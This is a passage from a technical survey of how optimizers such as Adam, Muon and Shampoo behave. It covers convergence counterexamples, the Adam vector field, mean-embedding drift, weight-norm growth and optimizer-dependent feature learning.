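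Heilman and Mohanty (2026) removed both restrictions in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They proved that slopes of $2+\delta$, −1 and −1 send Adam to the wrong end for every choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below 1, provided $\delta$ is small enough. The result also covers AdamW, and Muon when only one entry of the weight matrix can change. Muon then uses only the sign of its momentum, so two of every three steps go the wrong way.

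According to Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, at $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$ Adam drifts to the worst point on the interval only if $\delta$ is below about 0.0027. The average slope is then less than 0.0009, and the worst point is hardly worse than the best, with an average loss at most 0.0018 higher.

### Choosing the settings after the problem

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, object that these counterexamples reverse the order used in practice. Reddi and his co-authors fix $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and then look for a problem on which Adam fails, whereas practitioners start with a problem and then tune the settings. The order can change the answer, because every setting may fail on some problem even if every problem has settings that work.

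Zhang and colleagues consider a fixed training set split into $n$ minibatches. With randomly sampled minibatches and a decaying learning rate, they prove that Adam approaches points of zero average gradient, up to a remaining error, if $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and

$$1-\beta_2 \;\le\; c\,\frac{1-\beta_1^n}{n^5}$$

for some constant $c$ that depends on the problem. Smaller minibatches mean a larger $n$, so they call for a $\beta_2$ closer to 1. Taken literally, the condition is extreme. With 1,000 minibatches, $1-\beta_2$ would have to be around $10^{-15}$ times the constant. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the fifth power is necessary, but as it stands the theorem doesn't vouch for a setting such as 0.95.

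Their experiments are more reassuring. They trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The training error was small for almost every $\beta_1$ when $\beta_2$ was large, but about 1.4 times as large in part of the grid when both were small. They also reproduce results from an earlier study of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, in which the best $\beta_2$ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. These values fit the theory, although $\beta_2$ also affects training in other ways.

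Zhang and colleagues argue that a large $\beta_2$ is necessary as well as sufficient, because Adam can diverge to infinity on some problems when $\beta_2$ is small. Heilman and Mohanty find gaps in the proof of necessity. One of its conditions seems to require $\beta_1 < \sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$ this bound is 0.22, which excludes the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9. They suggest a different example that should repair the proof.

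Even where the convergence theorem applies, Adam generally reaches only a neighborhood of the points where the average gradient is zero. The neighborhood shrinks as $\beta_2$ approaches 1. If every minibatch gradient is also zero at those points, there is no noise there and Adam converges to them exactly. This can happen when a network is large enough to fit all its training examples at once. A language model can't do this on varied text, because the same opening words can have different continuations.

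The neighborhood also disappears if Adam's memory lengthens during training. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the Adam Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Barakat and Bianchi, 2018) analyzes Adam when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ approach 1 as the learning rate goes to zero. In this limit, Adam spends almost all its time near points where the average gradient is zero, provided the parameters remain bounded and $1-\beta_2$ is at most about four times $1-\beta_1$. The second-moment estimate then averages over so many minibatches that no single gradient affects it much, and the covariance goes to zero. The remaining error at ordinary settings therefore comes from a fixed $\beta_2$ below 1.

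### The Adam vector field

Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, describe where Adam goes instead. Their Adam vector field gives the average direction of its steps at each point in parameter space. For parameter $i$ it is

$$F_i(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{(1-\beta_1)\sum_k \beta_1^k\,\hat g_{i,k}}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\sum_k \beta_2^k\,\hat g_{i,k}^2}+\varepsilon}\right],$$

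where $\hat g_{i,k}$ is the gradient on the minibatch from $k$ steps ago, computed as if the parameters had been at $\theta$ all along. They prove for a large class of problems that, if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough, Adam follows this field and converges to a point where the field is zero. Such a point is typically not one where the average gradient is zero.

For $\beta_2$ close to 1, the field has two leading terms:

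$$F_i \;\approx\; -A\,g_i \;+\; (1-\beta_2)\,B\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g_i^{\,3}\big],$$

with $A$ and $B$ both positive. The first is the average gradient, rescaled. The second is proportional to the average cube of the minibatch gradient, which keeps the gradient's sign and gives large values extra weight. At a minimum of the average loss, $g_i$ is zero but the average cube need not be.

In the 90/10 example, the average cube at $\theta = 0.1$ is $0.9\times 0.1^3 - 0.1\times 0.9^3 = -0.072$, so Adam lowers $\theta$. If we replace $v$ by the average squared gradient, the field is zero at about

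$$\theta \approx 0.1 - \frac{(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)}{1-\beta_1\beta_2}\cdot\frac{0.4}{M},$$

where $M$ is the number of examples in a minibatch. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and single examples, Adam settles near 0.086, and its average loss is about 0.2 percent above the minimum. With 32 examples per minibatch, it settles at 0.0996. Ordinary Adam thus makes the same kind of error as sign steps, but a much smaller one.

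The approximation also shows that the problem is worse when the slopes arrive at random than when they follow a fixed cycle. If slopes of $2+\delta$ and −1 arrive with probabilities of one third and two thirds, Adam can move uphill on the average loss when the average slope is up to about 0.017, roughly twenty times the limit for the cycle. This limit is still only about 1 percent of the typical size of a single slope.

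### The symmetry theorem

Dereich and colleagues prove when Adam reaches the minimum for problems where the loss is the squared distance between the parameters and a data point, and the data take at most two values, as in the 90/10 example. Their Adam symmetry theorem assumes that $\beta_1^2 < \beta_2$ and that the learning rate falls to zero at a suitable pace. Adam then converges to the minimum for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which for two distinct values means a 50/50 split. Stochastic gradient descent converges to the minimum for any split.

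With this loss, Adam reaches the true minimum at every batch size if the data are bounded and symmetric, even if they take more than two values. But real data are seldom exactly symmetric, so Adam rarely does this within this class of problems.

A second theorem limits the size of the error for a wider class of bowl-shaped losses, on the assumption that Adam's parameters stay bounded. For large enough minibatches, the distance from the minimum after $t$ steps is at most

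$$c\,\frac{1-\beta_2}{M} + c'\sqrt{\eta_t},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The second term is the ordinary error from taking steps of finite size on noisy gradients, which stochastic gradient descent has too. The first is Adam's own shift, and it remains however long training lasts.

For $M = 32$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the fraction $(1-\beta_2)/M$ is 1/640. In the 90/10 example the constant is about 0.28, so the shift is about 0.0004. If we ignore the constants, the shift exceeds the ordinary error only when the learning rate is below 1/409,600, or about $2.4\times10^{-6}$. GPT-3's learning rate fell from $6\times10^{-5}$ to $6\times10^{-6}$, staying above this threshold. Llama 3's ended below it, at $8\times10^{-7}$, but large language models train on much larger minibatches, and a tenfold increase in $M$ lowers the threshold a hundredfold,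 so the shift in such runs should be well below the ordinary error.

That comparison doesn't account for the fact that the ordinary error fluctuates around the resting point and largely averages out, while the shift always has the same direction. A small shift could therefore have a consistent effect even when it is hard to detect in the noise of a single step.

Dereich and colleagues also tested the theory in simulations. In one set, about 91 percent of the data were at 0.1 and 9 percent at −1, close to the split in the worked example. They ran Adam for up to 600,000 steps with different values of $\beta_2$ and minibatches of one to six examples. The shift appeared to shrink in proportion to $1-\beta_2$ and to $1/M$, so the bound describes how the shift actually scales. They repeated the tests with smooth, skewed distributions, in some cases for 3 million steps.

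These results concern problems with a single minimum, but a large network's loss has many. None of these papers measures the shift in a language model.

### Which components benefit?

Adam's average step for a parameter can be written as a sum over training examples:

$$-\eta\sum_x p(x)\,w_i(x)\,g_i(x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the frequency of example $x$, $g_i(x)$ is its gradient for parameter $i$, and $w_i(x)$ is the average factor that Adam applies to that gradient. The factors are always positive, but with single-example minibatches, an example with a large gradient gets a smaller factor. If the factors were the same for every example, Adam would only rescale the average gradient. In the 90/10 problem, a resting point of 0.086 means each rare example counts about 15 percent less than each common one. With 32 examples per minibatch, the difference is about half a percent.

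The factors also differ between parameters. If an example has an unusually large gradient for one parameter and an ordinary one for another, Adam reduces its weight only for the first. Different components of the network can therefore in effect train on slightly different mixtures of the same data, and in general no single reweighting of the training set would reproduce Adam's behavior for the whole network.

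A component that serves common examples can gain from this. Suppose that lowering $\theta$ in the 90/10 problem strengthens such a component. Lowering $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.086 then makes the component stronger but raises the average loss. Stored momentum can't explain the extra strength, because the component keeps it for as long as training continues. The extra strength therefore meets the first two conditions for independent gain: the component's influence grows, and no reduction of the shared loss accounts for the growth.

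It is less clear whether this meets the third condition, a lasting property of the component itself. A component might well have gentle slopes on many examples and steep ones on a few throughout training, but that pattern depends on the data and the rest of the network as much as on the component. The advantage also falls by 97 percent when the batch size rises from 1 to 32. It seems more accurate to call this a shifted target, with a different shift for each parameter.

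The shift could be much larger for a parameter that is rarely active. For example, the input embedding of a rare token receives a gradient of zero from every minibatch that doesn't contain the token. If hundreds of steps pass between appearances, both of Adam's averages decay almost to zero. The next gradient $\hat g$ then sets $m$ to $0.1\,\hat g$ and $\sqrt v$ to $0.22\,|\hat g|$. The size of $\hat g$ cancels when Adam divides $m$ by $\sqrt v$, so the parameter moves by a total of about $5.8\eta$ over this step and the later ones as $m$ fades, as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

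For such a parameter, Adam at its usual settings behaves like sign descent. If the token's examples split 90/10 as before and appear one at a time, the parameter settles near the median. Large batches make this situation uncommon, because with a million tokens per minibatch, a token that appears once every 200 steps occurs only once in 200 million tokens.

Because the factors $w_i(x)$ are positive, if strengthening a parameter would raise the loss on every example, every term in the sum pushes it down and Adam weakens it, however rare the parameter is. Minibatch noise therefore can't sustain a parameter that helps on no training example. But it can favor one that helps a little on many examples and does greater harm on a few, which is the pattern of slopes in the counterexample of Reddi and his co-authors.

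## Do optimizers move parameters in directions that leave the loss unchanged?

Some changes to a network's parameters leave the loss on every training example unchanged. Minibatch gradients have no component along these directions, so to first order plain gradient descent doesn't move the parameters along them, but Adam and momentum can. This movement adds nothing to the accounting identity, so it is an obvious place to look for a component that grows without lowering the loss.

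### The average output embedding

A language model's last layer holds one vector $e_i$, called an output embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each embedding with $h$, a vector it has computed from the text so far. The results are scores called logits, $l_i = \langle e_i, h\rangle$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}} .$$

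Adding the same vector $u$ to every embedding adds $\langle u, h\rangle$ to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number, so the probabilities don't change.

The loss therefore has zero slope along this shift for every choice of $u$, so the gradients of all the embeddings must sum to zero. The gradient for token $i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,h$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for the rest. The probabilities $p_i$ and the $y_i$ each sum to one, so the gradients do sum to zero.

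Under gradient descent, the updates to the token embeddings sum to zero, so the mean embedding doesn't change. Heavy-ball momentum also keeps the mean fixed, because it accumulates gradients that sum to zero at each step. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) showed in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that Adam's updates generally don't sum to zero, because Adam gives each token its own scaling factor.

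Suppose $h$ is the single number 1 and three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first token comes next, the gradients are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If the third token is rare, so that Adam multiplies its gradient by 4 and the other two by 1, the embeddings move by $+0.4\eta$, $-0.3\eta$ and $-0.4\eta$, and their mean falls by $0.1\eta$.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, gives the exact drift per step. In each coordinate, the mean embedding changes by

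$$-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_i(d_i, m_i),$$

where $d_i$ is Adam's scaling factor for token $i$, $m_i$ is the token's momentum, and the covariance runs over the vocabulary. In the example the covariance is 0.1.

If Adam's factors were fixed, the drift would end once every token's average gradient reached zero, but they keep changing. While a token is absent from the data, its gradients mostly push its logit down and its second-moment estimate decays. Adam therefore amplifies the downward pushes more and more until the token appears again.

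Kar compared twelve optimizers on a small classifier with 512 classes. Gradient descent, both common forms of momentum, Shampoo and Muon kept the mean embedding fixed up to rounding error. Others, including Adam, Lion and sign descent, moved it by at least 0.36 in 300 steps. But developers who train a model mostly with Muon usually still use AdamW for the output embeddings, as DeepSeek did for V4, so the mean embedding can drift in those models too.

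### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's second-moment estimate is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs (the linear fits had an average $R^2$ of 0.85). A token 100 times rarer than another therefore gets a scaling factor about ten times as large. Their fix, Coupled Adam, averages the second-moment estimates over the vocabulary, so every embedding has the same scaling factor in a given coordinate and the updates cancel again.

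They trained pairs of models that differed only in how Adam treated the embeddings:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Mean embedding norm, Adam | Coupled | Test loss, Adam | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 2.14 | 0.11 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.67 | 0.05 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.87 | 0.23 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.68 | 0.10 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
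| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.96 | 0.49 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. In the smallest model, with ordinary Adam, the length of the mean embedding vector was 82 percent of the embeddings' average length, so most of a typical embedding's length was a shift that all tokens shared. Coupled Adam cut this ratio to 3 percent.

Coupled Adam's effect on the loss is less clear. It lowered the loss in the smallest model, but in the larger ones it raised the loss at the shorter training lengths and left it about the same at the longer ones. It also slows learning for rare tokens relative to common ones, so even the improvement in the smallest model may not come from removing the drift.

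All of these models used weight tying, so the same table also turns input tokens into vectors. Shifting the whole table therefore changes what the first layer receives, and the shift is no longer an exact symmetry of the network. The loss can have a slope along the shift, and moving the mean might lower it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying explains the drift that remains under Coupled Adam, such as the 0.49 in the last row, but they didn't test this.

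### Why a harmless shift can ruin a training run

Without weight tying, one can undo the drift by subtracting the mean from all the output embeddings after every step. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) found that this centering makes a large difference to training at high learning rates, even though in exact arithmetic it changes neither the probabilities nor any gradient and so should make none. The experiments covered models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At the high end, models without centering diverged, while centered ones had no significant instability.

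The summary measure is the final loss minus the best loss, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest model, centering reduced it from 0.412 to 0.061 without tying and from 0.330 to 0.066 with tying.

Rounding explains this. If one of eleven tokens has a logit of 128.5 and the other ten have logits of 128, the first should get a probability of 0.142. But the 16-bit number format common in training can't represent 128.5 and rounds it to 128, which lowers the probability to 0.091. If all the logits were 128 lower, the format would store them exactly.

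Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested this explanation by changing only the precision of the output layer. They trained models of 28 million parameters on about 28 times the compute-optimal amount of data. The logits grew at every precision, but the lowest-precision run diverged first, a mixed-precision run diverged later, and the 32-bit run stayed stable. Growing logits were therefore not enough to cause divergence without rounding error.

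Training only the output layer by gradient descent with momentum kept the logits nearly constant and prevented the failure, even in mixed precision. In larger models, AdamW with a longer momentum and centering still diverged at the highest learning rate, so the moving mean is probably not the only cause of these failures.

### Weights whose length doesn't matter

Other symmetries lead gradient descent to preserve other quantities. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reviews these quantities and compares them to the conservation laws of physics. For example, because of the doubling-and-halving symmetry of ReLU networks, gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the difference between the squared lengths of the weights into a neuron and the weights out of it. In *Keep the Momentum* (2024), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré proved that ReLU networks have no such conservation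 law under momentum.

The case that researchers have studied most involves normalization layers, which rescale their input to a standard size. Multiplying the weights $w$ just before such a layer by a positive number has no effect on its output, so the loss depends on the direction of $w$ but not on its length, or norm. The slope along $w$ is zero:

$$\langle w, g\rangle = 0 .$$

The gradient is always at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient step therefore lengthens them slightly, by

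$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2 .$$

Momentum adds gradients from earlier steps. Each was at right angles to the weights when the optimizer computed it, but the weights have turned since then, and the old gradients now push them partly outwards. Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *AdamP*, derived the result for heavy ball:

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert m_t\rVert^2 + 2\eta^2\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\beta^{t-k}\lVert m_k\rVert^2 .$$

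The last term is the extra growth. If steps have the same lengths with and without momentum, the squared norm eventually grows by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{1-\beta}$$

more with momentum, which is 19 at $\beta = 0.9$.

For example, suppose that training starts at $w = (1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, and that the first gradient is $(0, 1)$ and all later ones are zero. Gradient descent stops at $(1, -0.1)$, where the norm is 1.005. Heavy ball keeps moving in a straight line to $(1, -1)$, where the norm is 1.41.

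Heo and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with momentum and no weight decay. The average weight norm rose from 1.35 after the first pass through the data to 4.34 at the end. When they removed the outward part of each update, it rose only from 1.25 to 2.10, and accuracy improved from 67.9 to 70.2 percent. Training with well-chosen weight decay instead also stopped the growth and reached 70.4 percent accuracy.

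### What a larger norm does

A step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one, so a larger norm slows learning. Under gradient descent, doubling the norm also halves the gradient, so the weights turn only a quarter as fast. Adam cancels the change in the gradient's size, so they turn half as fast. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, describe this as a brake that is weaker for adaptive optimizers. For gradient descent at a constant learning rate without weight decay, they show that the effective step size $\Phi = \eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ follows

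$$\Phi_{t+1} = \frac{\Phi_t}{1+\Phi_t^2\,\lVert\bar g_t\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar g$ is the gradient at unit norm. The effective step can therefore only shrink.

*How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) models training in which successive gradients are unrelated noise. Adam averages gradients instead of adding them up, so at $\beta_1 = 0.9$ its squared step length is 1/19 of what it would be without momentum. These shorter steps almost exactly cancel the factor of 19 in the growth of the weights' squared norm, unless the optimizer's memory of past gradients is about as long as the time over which weight decay acts.

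AdEMAMix avoids this cancellation because of its extra slow average. Graldi and colleagues trained language models of 124 million parameters with AdEMAMix and AdamW at the same constant learning rate. The slow average accounted for only about 5 percent of the squared step length, but it pushed in nearly the same direction for thousands of steps. The squared norm of the weights grew to 42 times its value under AdamW, and the direction of the weights changed about a sixth as fast. Weight decay had already removed about half of the increase in norm that the slow average would otherwise have caused.

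Graldi and colleagues then rescaled AdamW's weight matrices after each step to match the norms recorded in an AdEMAMix run, and did the reverse for AdEMAMix. AdamW recovered most of the gap in loss, and AdEMAMix lost most of its advantage. Much of AdEMAMix's success therefore comes from a hidden slowdown in learning, similar to the effect of a falling learning rate. This weakens the case that very old gradients help because they still point towards lower loss.

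The outward movement affects training mainly by increasing the weight norm, which slows later steps. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that in its Muon runs, this movement barely changed how far the weights turned in the same step.

### Does any component gain influence?

Norm growth is the closest example so far of a component growing without helping to lower the loss. The loss has no slope along the outward direction at any step. The earlier energy argument for heavy ball doesn't rule out this growth, because it covers fixed directions and the outward direction turns with the weights.

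Yet the growth doesn't increase a component's influence on the outputs, because the normalization layer divides it out. This cancellation is exact only in an idealized network. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases and residual connections (paths that carry a layer's input around it) among the features that make real networks only approximately insensitive to weight norms. Heo and colleagues found that their fix barely helped a Transformer language model, whose weights weren't scale-invariant. Where the norm does affect the outputs, the loss generally changes with it, so its gradient can counteract the growth.

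A larger norm could still help a component survive, which also counts under the first condition for independent gain. Under Adam, a matrix with six times the norm turns a sixth as fast, so whatever it computes lasts longer against gradients that would change it. But the larger norm slows every change to the matrix's direction, including changes that would strengthen a circuit there. This protection also doesn't seem to depend on a lasting property of the component. In the analysis by Graldi and colleagues, the norm depends on the length of the updates and on how consistently they point the same way. Adam makes update lengths similar across the network. Consistency comes either from the optimizer's memory, which all the matrices share, or from a persistent gradient, and following that gradient lowers the shared loss.

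The drift of the mean embedding gives no token an advantage either, because it shifts every logit equally. Adam's uneven scaling does change the predictions for individual rare tokens, but it weakens them. Kar studied a token that appears once every $N$ steps under RMSProp. With $\kappa = N(1-\beta_2)$, the predicted probability settles at about

$$\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

times the token's true frequency when $N$ is large. That is 77 percent at $\kappa = 1$ and 3 percent at $\kappa = 10$. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 4,096 tokens per minibatch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about one in 80,000. With 4 million tokens per minibatch, the threshold is about one in 80 million.

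When a trained model learns from new data, tokens missing from that data get only tiny pushes toward lower probability. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that Adam enlarges these pushes to nearly the full learning rate, so the tokens' output embeddings drift steadily in one direction. The paper links this drift to the model losing earlier abilities. The drift slightly lowers the loss on the new data, so it is not neutral, but it can raise the loss on the old data by much more.

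### Comparison with neutral drift

Genetic drift can make a gene variant common even if it is neutral, meaning it affects neither survival nor reproduction. Parameter movement in a direction that leaves the loss unchanged is similar in that it can't be explained by a benefit to the model as a whole.

The two cases here are less random than genetic drift, though. A neutral variant is as likely to become rarer as more common, whereas momentum in these examples consistently lengthens the weights, and Adam can push the mean embedding the same way for a long time. Mutation bias is a closer parallel because if one kind of mutation happens more often than its reverse, neutral DNA changes steadily in one direction without any selection. Another difference from drift is that gene variants compete for a fixed number of places in the population, while one weight matrix can grow without making another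 smaller.

A network's parameters drift randomly only along directions where the average loss is flat but the loss on individual examples is not. Minibatch gradients along these directions are nonzero but average to zero. Along an exact symmetry, the gradient for every single example is zero, so minibatch noise gives plain gradient descent no first-order push.

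## Does the choice of optimizer change which features a network learns?

A network's loss can have many minima that fit the training data equally well, and different optimizers can reach different ones. Suppose a model with two weights predicts $2w_1 + w_2$ for its only training example, and the correct answer is 5. Every pair of weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ gives zero loss. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at $(2, 1)$ because it moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount and ends close to $(1.67, 1.67)$. For an input of $(0, 1)$, which contains only the second feature, the model trained with gradient descent predicts 1 and the one trained with sign descent predicts about 1.67.

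Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much S&P 500 stock prices would fluctuate the next day. They compared the twelve combinations in pairs on 564,795 held-out observations, and 59 of the 66 pairs showed no statistically significant difference in error.

Networks trained with different optimizers can make different predictions even when their errors are almost the same size. In one test, networks of the same architecture started from identical weights and saw the same data in the same order, so only the optimizer varied. In 11 of 12 comparisons, their predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimizer. The gap between predictions was 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7 percent.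 One type of network, the LSTM, relied more on the recent past when trained with Adam and more on the middle of its 100-day window when trained with Muon.

Models can disagree a lot on this task because daily price movements are very noisy. A simple linear model had a lower average error than any of the networks. Failing to detect a difference between two errors also doesn't prove that they are equal. Only 31 of the 66 pairs passed a test for having errors within 0.005 of each other, when the typical error was about 0.58.

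### Low-rank solutions

Singh compared how well nine optimizers recovered a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. The matrix had rank 3, so three singular directions describe it completely. Every optimizer fitted the measurements almost perfectly, but they found different matrices. In every run, gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one scaling factor for all parameters came closer to the hidden matrix than the other five, which included Adam and Lion.

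Adam's relative error was 0.570, compared with 0.201 for the version with a shared factor. Adam's solution had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions a matrix uses) of 14.5, compared with 5.4. Gradient descent from small starting weights strengthens the large singular directions first and can fit the data before the small ones have grown much. Adam weakens this order by giving parameters with small gradients relatively large steps. Those larger steps also make Adam fast, and the version with a shared factor needed about eight times as many steps.

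Singh also gave each row of weights its own factor, which removes Adam's dependence on the choice of axes but keeps some step sizes unequal. The error fell only to 0.461, so this dependence explains about 30 percent of the gap.

The division between the two groups has exceptions. Sign descent with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough, and Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of the five matrix sizes Singh tried. But a similar difference appeared in small transformers that learned modular addition. The changes to the attention heads' query–key products during training had an average effective rank of 12.3 under SGD, 14.2 under Adam with a shared factor and 17.1 under ordinary Adam.

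### Choosing an optimizer for the solution it finds

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should judge optimizers by the kind of solution they produce as well as by their speed. The optimizer helps determine which functions training can reach, among those the architecture allows the network to represent.

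Their first example, on forgetting, trained a small network on three tasks in sequence, each with the pixels of MNIST images (handwritten digits) shuffled differently. Starting from the same weights, the network trained with Shampoo had better average accuracy across the three tasks at the end than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and its hidden activations had a lower effective rank. In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time. By the end, it was accurate only on the last pair when trained with Adam, even at a lower learning rate, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo.

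Pascanu and colleagues suggest that Shampoo forgets less because its preconditioner accounts for how changing one weight affects the loss gradient for other weights. This would reduce wasted movement that disturbs what the network has already learned. They describe these small experiments as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

Their second example is a preconditioner designed to produce sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies the slope of each weight $\theta_i$ by $|\theta_i|^\beta$, where $\beta > 0$. At $\beta = 1$, a weight of 1 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.01 with the same slope. Training therefore mostly changes the large weights, and one can delete many of the small ones afterwards with little effect.

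This optimizer favors a weight based on its size, but to first order every weight still moves downhill on the loss or stays where it is. Changing the model can produce the same effect. If we write a positive weight as $\theta = \varphi^2$, a small gradient step on $\varphi$ changes $\theta$ by about $-4\eta\,\theta g$, which is the same rule at $\beta = 1$ with a different learning rate. Pascanu and colleagues accept that reparameterizing a model may achieve whatever changing the optimizer can, but point out that anyone fine-tuning an existing model can't easily change its architecture.

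### Learning features in sequence or together

Dragutinović and colleagues use a simple model to explain how Muon changes the order of learning. A network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearities has to learn a target matrix, and each singular direction of the target acts as a feature with strength $s$. Write $a$ for the weight that each layer gives to one feature, so the network's current strength for it is $a^2$. Gradient descent with small steps then follows

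$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,(s - a^2) .$$

The factor $a$ appears because each layer's slope is proportional to the weight in the other layer. Growth is therefore very slow at first, and the strongest feature leaves this slow phase first.

Muon without momentum gives every singular direction of the step equal size, which removes the dependence on $a$ and $s$:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1 \quad\text{until}\quad a^2 = s .$$

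Suppose two features have strengths 4 and 1, and $a$ starts at 0.01 for both. By the time gradient descent has learned 99 percent of the strong feature, it has learned only 0.4 percent of the weak one. Under the simplified Muon, both features grow together. The weak one is fully learned at time 1, when the strong one is a quarter learned. The strong one is fully learned at time 2.

Gradient descent tends to build up a solution in this way, which researchers call a simplicity bias. Early in training, the network uses only a few features, so it may find a simple pattern before it can fit a more complicated one.

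Attention heads show a similar difference. Dragutinović and colleagues analyze a single layer of linear attention that infers a linear rule from examples in its input. Each head learns one direction in the data, and $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. Under gradient descent, a head that starts at a small size $\epsilon$ stays small for time proportional to $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon)$ and then grows quickly, so the heads develop one after another. Under the simplified Muon, all heads grow at the same rate, and with long inputs each finishes in time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. In a simulation with twenty heads and only two directions to learn, gradient descent activated as many heads as the task needed, while the simplified Muon activated all twenty.

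These results assume very small starting weights that line up with the main directions of the data. In that setting, gradient descent favors components that start out strong more than the simplified Muon does. Doubling $\epsilon$ halves the wait under gradient descent but makes no difference under the simplified Muon in the limit of small starting weights. Adam is harder to analyze, but sign descent follows the same equations as the simplified Muon in the simplest linear networks, so Adam probably loses much of the simplicity bias too.

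### A misleading pixel

To test the theory on a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small image classifier on MNIST digits with one extra pixel lit in each image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so the classifier could use either the handwriting or the pixel. In some test images, they moved the pixel to a different digit's position to see which feature the classifier relied on.

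After ten passes through the data, the classifier trained with SGD followed the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. The SGD result remained stable when training continued to 100 passes. Both features could still be recovered from the last hidden layer of either network with a linear classifier, so Muon had given the pixel more weight without erasing the handwriting feature.

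Whether SGD or Muon did better depended on the pixel's brightness. With a dimmer pixel, the handwriting was the stronger feature, and SGD learned it first, which helped on images without the pixel. With a bright enough pixel, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. The same reversal occurred when only 90 or 95 percent of the training images contained the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD at the standard brightness, which contradicts earlier claims that simplicity bias always hurts when the data contain a misleading shortcut.

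### Finding shared structure

A second set of experiments tested whether networks could apply one rule across different settings. One network had seven input encoders and seven output decoders connected by a shared middle layer. Every encoder-decoder pair had to perform the same simple task on four numbers, but training included only 14 of the 49 pairs. With SGD, the network also solved the 35 pairs left out of training. With the simplified Muon, it learned the training pairs equally well but did poorly on the others.

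A solution that all the pairs share receives gradients from all of them, so gradient descent strengthens it faster than it strengthens a separate solution for each pair. The simplified Muon takes equal steps, which removes this advantage.

In another test, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but it couldn't when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW.

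SGD lost this advantage when Dragutinović and colleagues added layer normalization or feedforward layers, or switched to cross-entropy loss. After any of these changes, neither SGD nor Muon led the network to learn the missing step. Since all three features are standard in language models, the experiment is weak evidence about how SGD and Muon would compare there. It does support the idea that the order of learning matters, because at some learning rates AdamW did better on the missing step when the researchers activated the network's weights one part at a time.

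### Where Muon does better

Muon's equal growth can also help. In Singh's matrix experiments, Muon recovered an exactly low-rank target better than gradient descent, but gradient descent did better once more than about 4 percent of the target's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) lay outside the top three directions. Growing every direction equally is useful if all the directions contain signal, but it also speeds up the fitting of small directions that don't matter.

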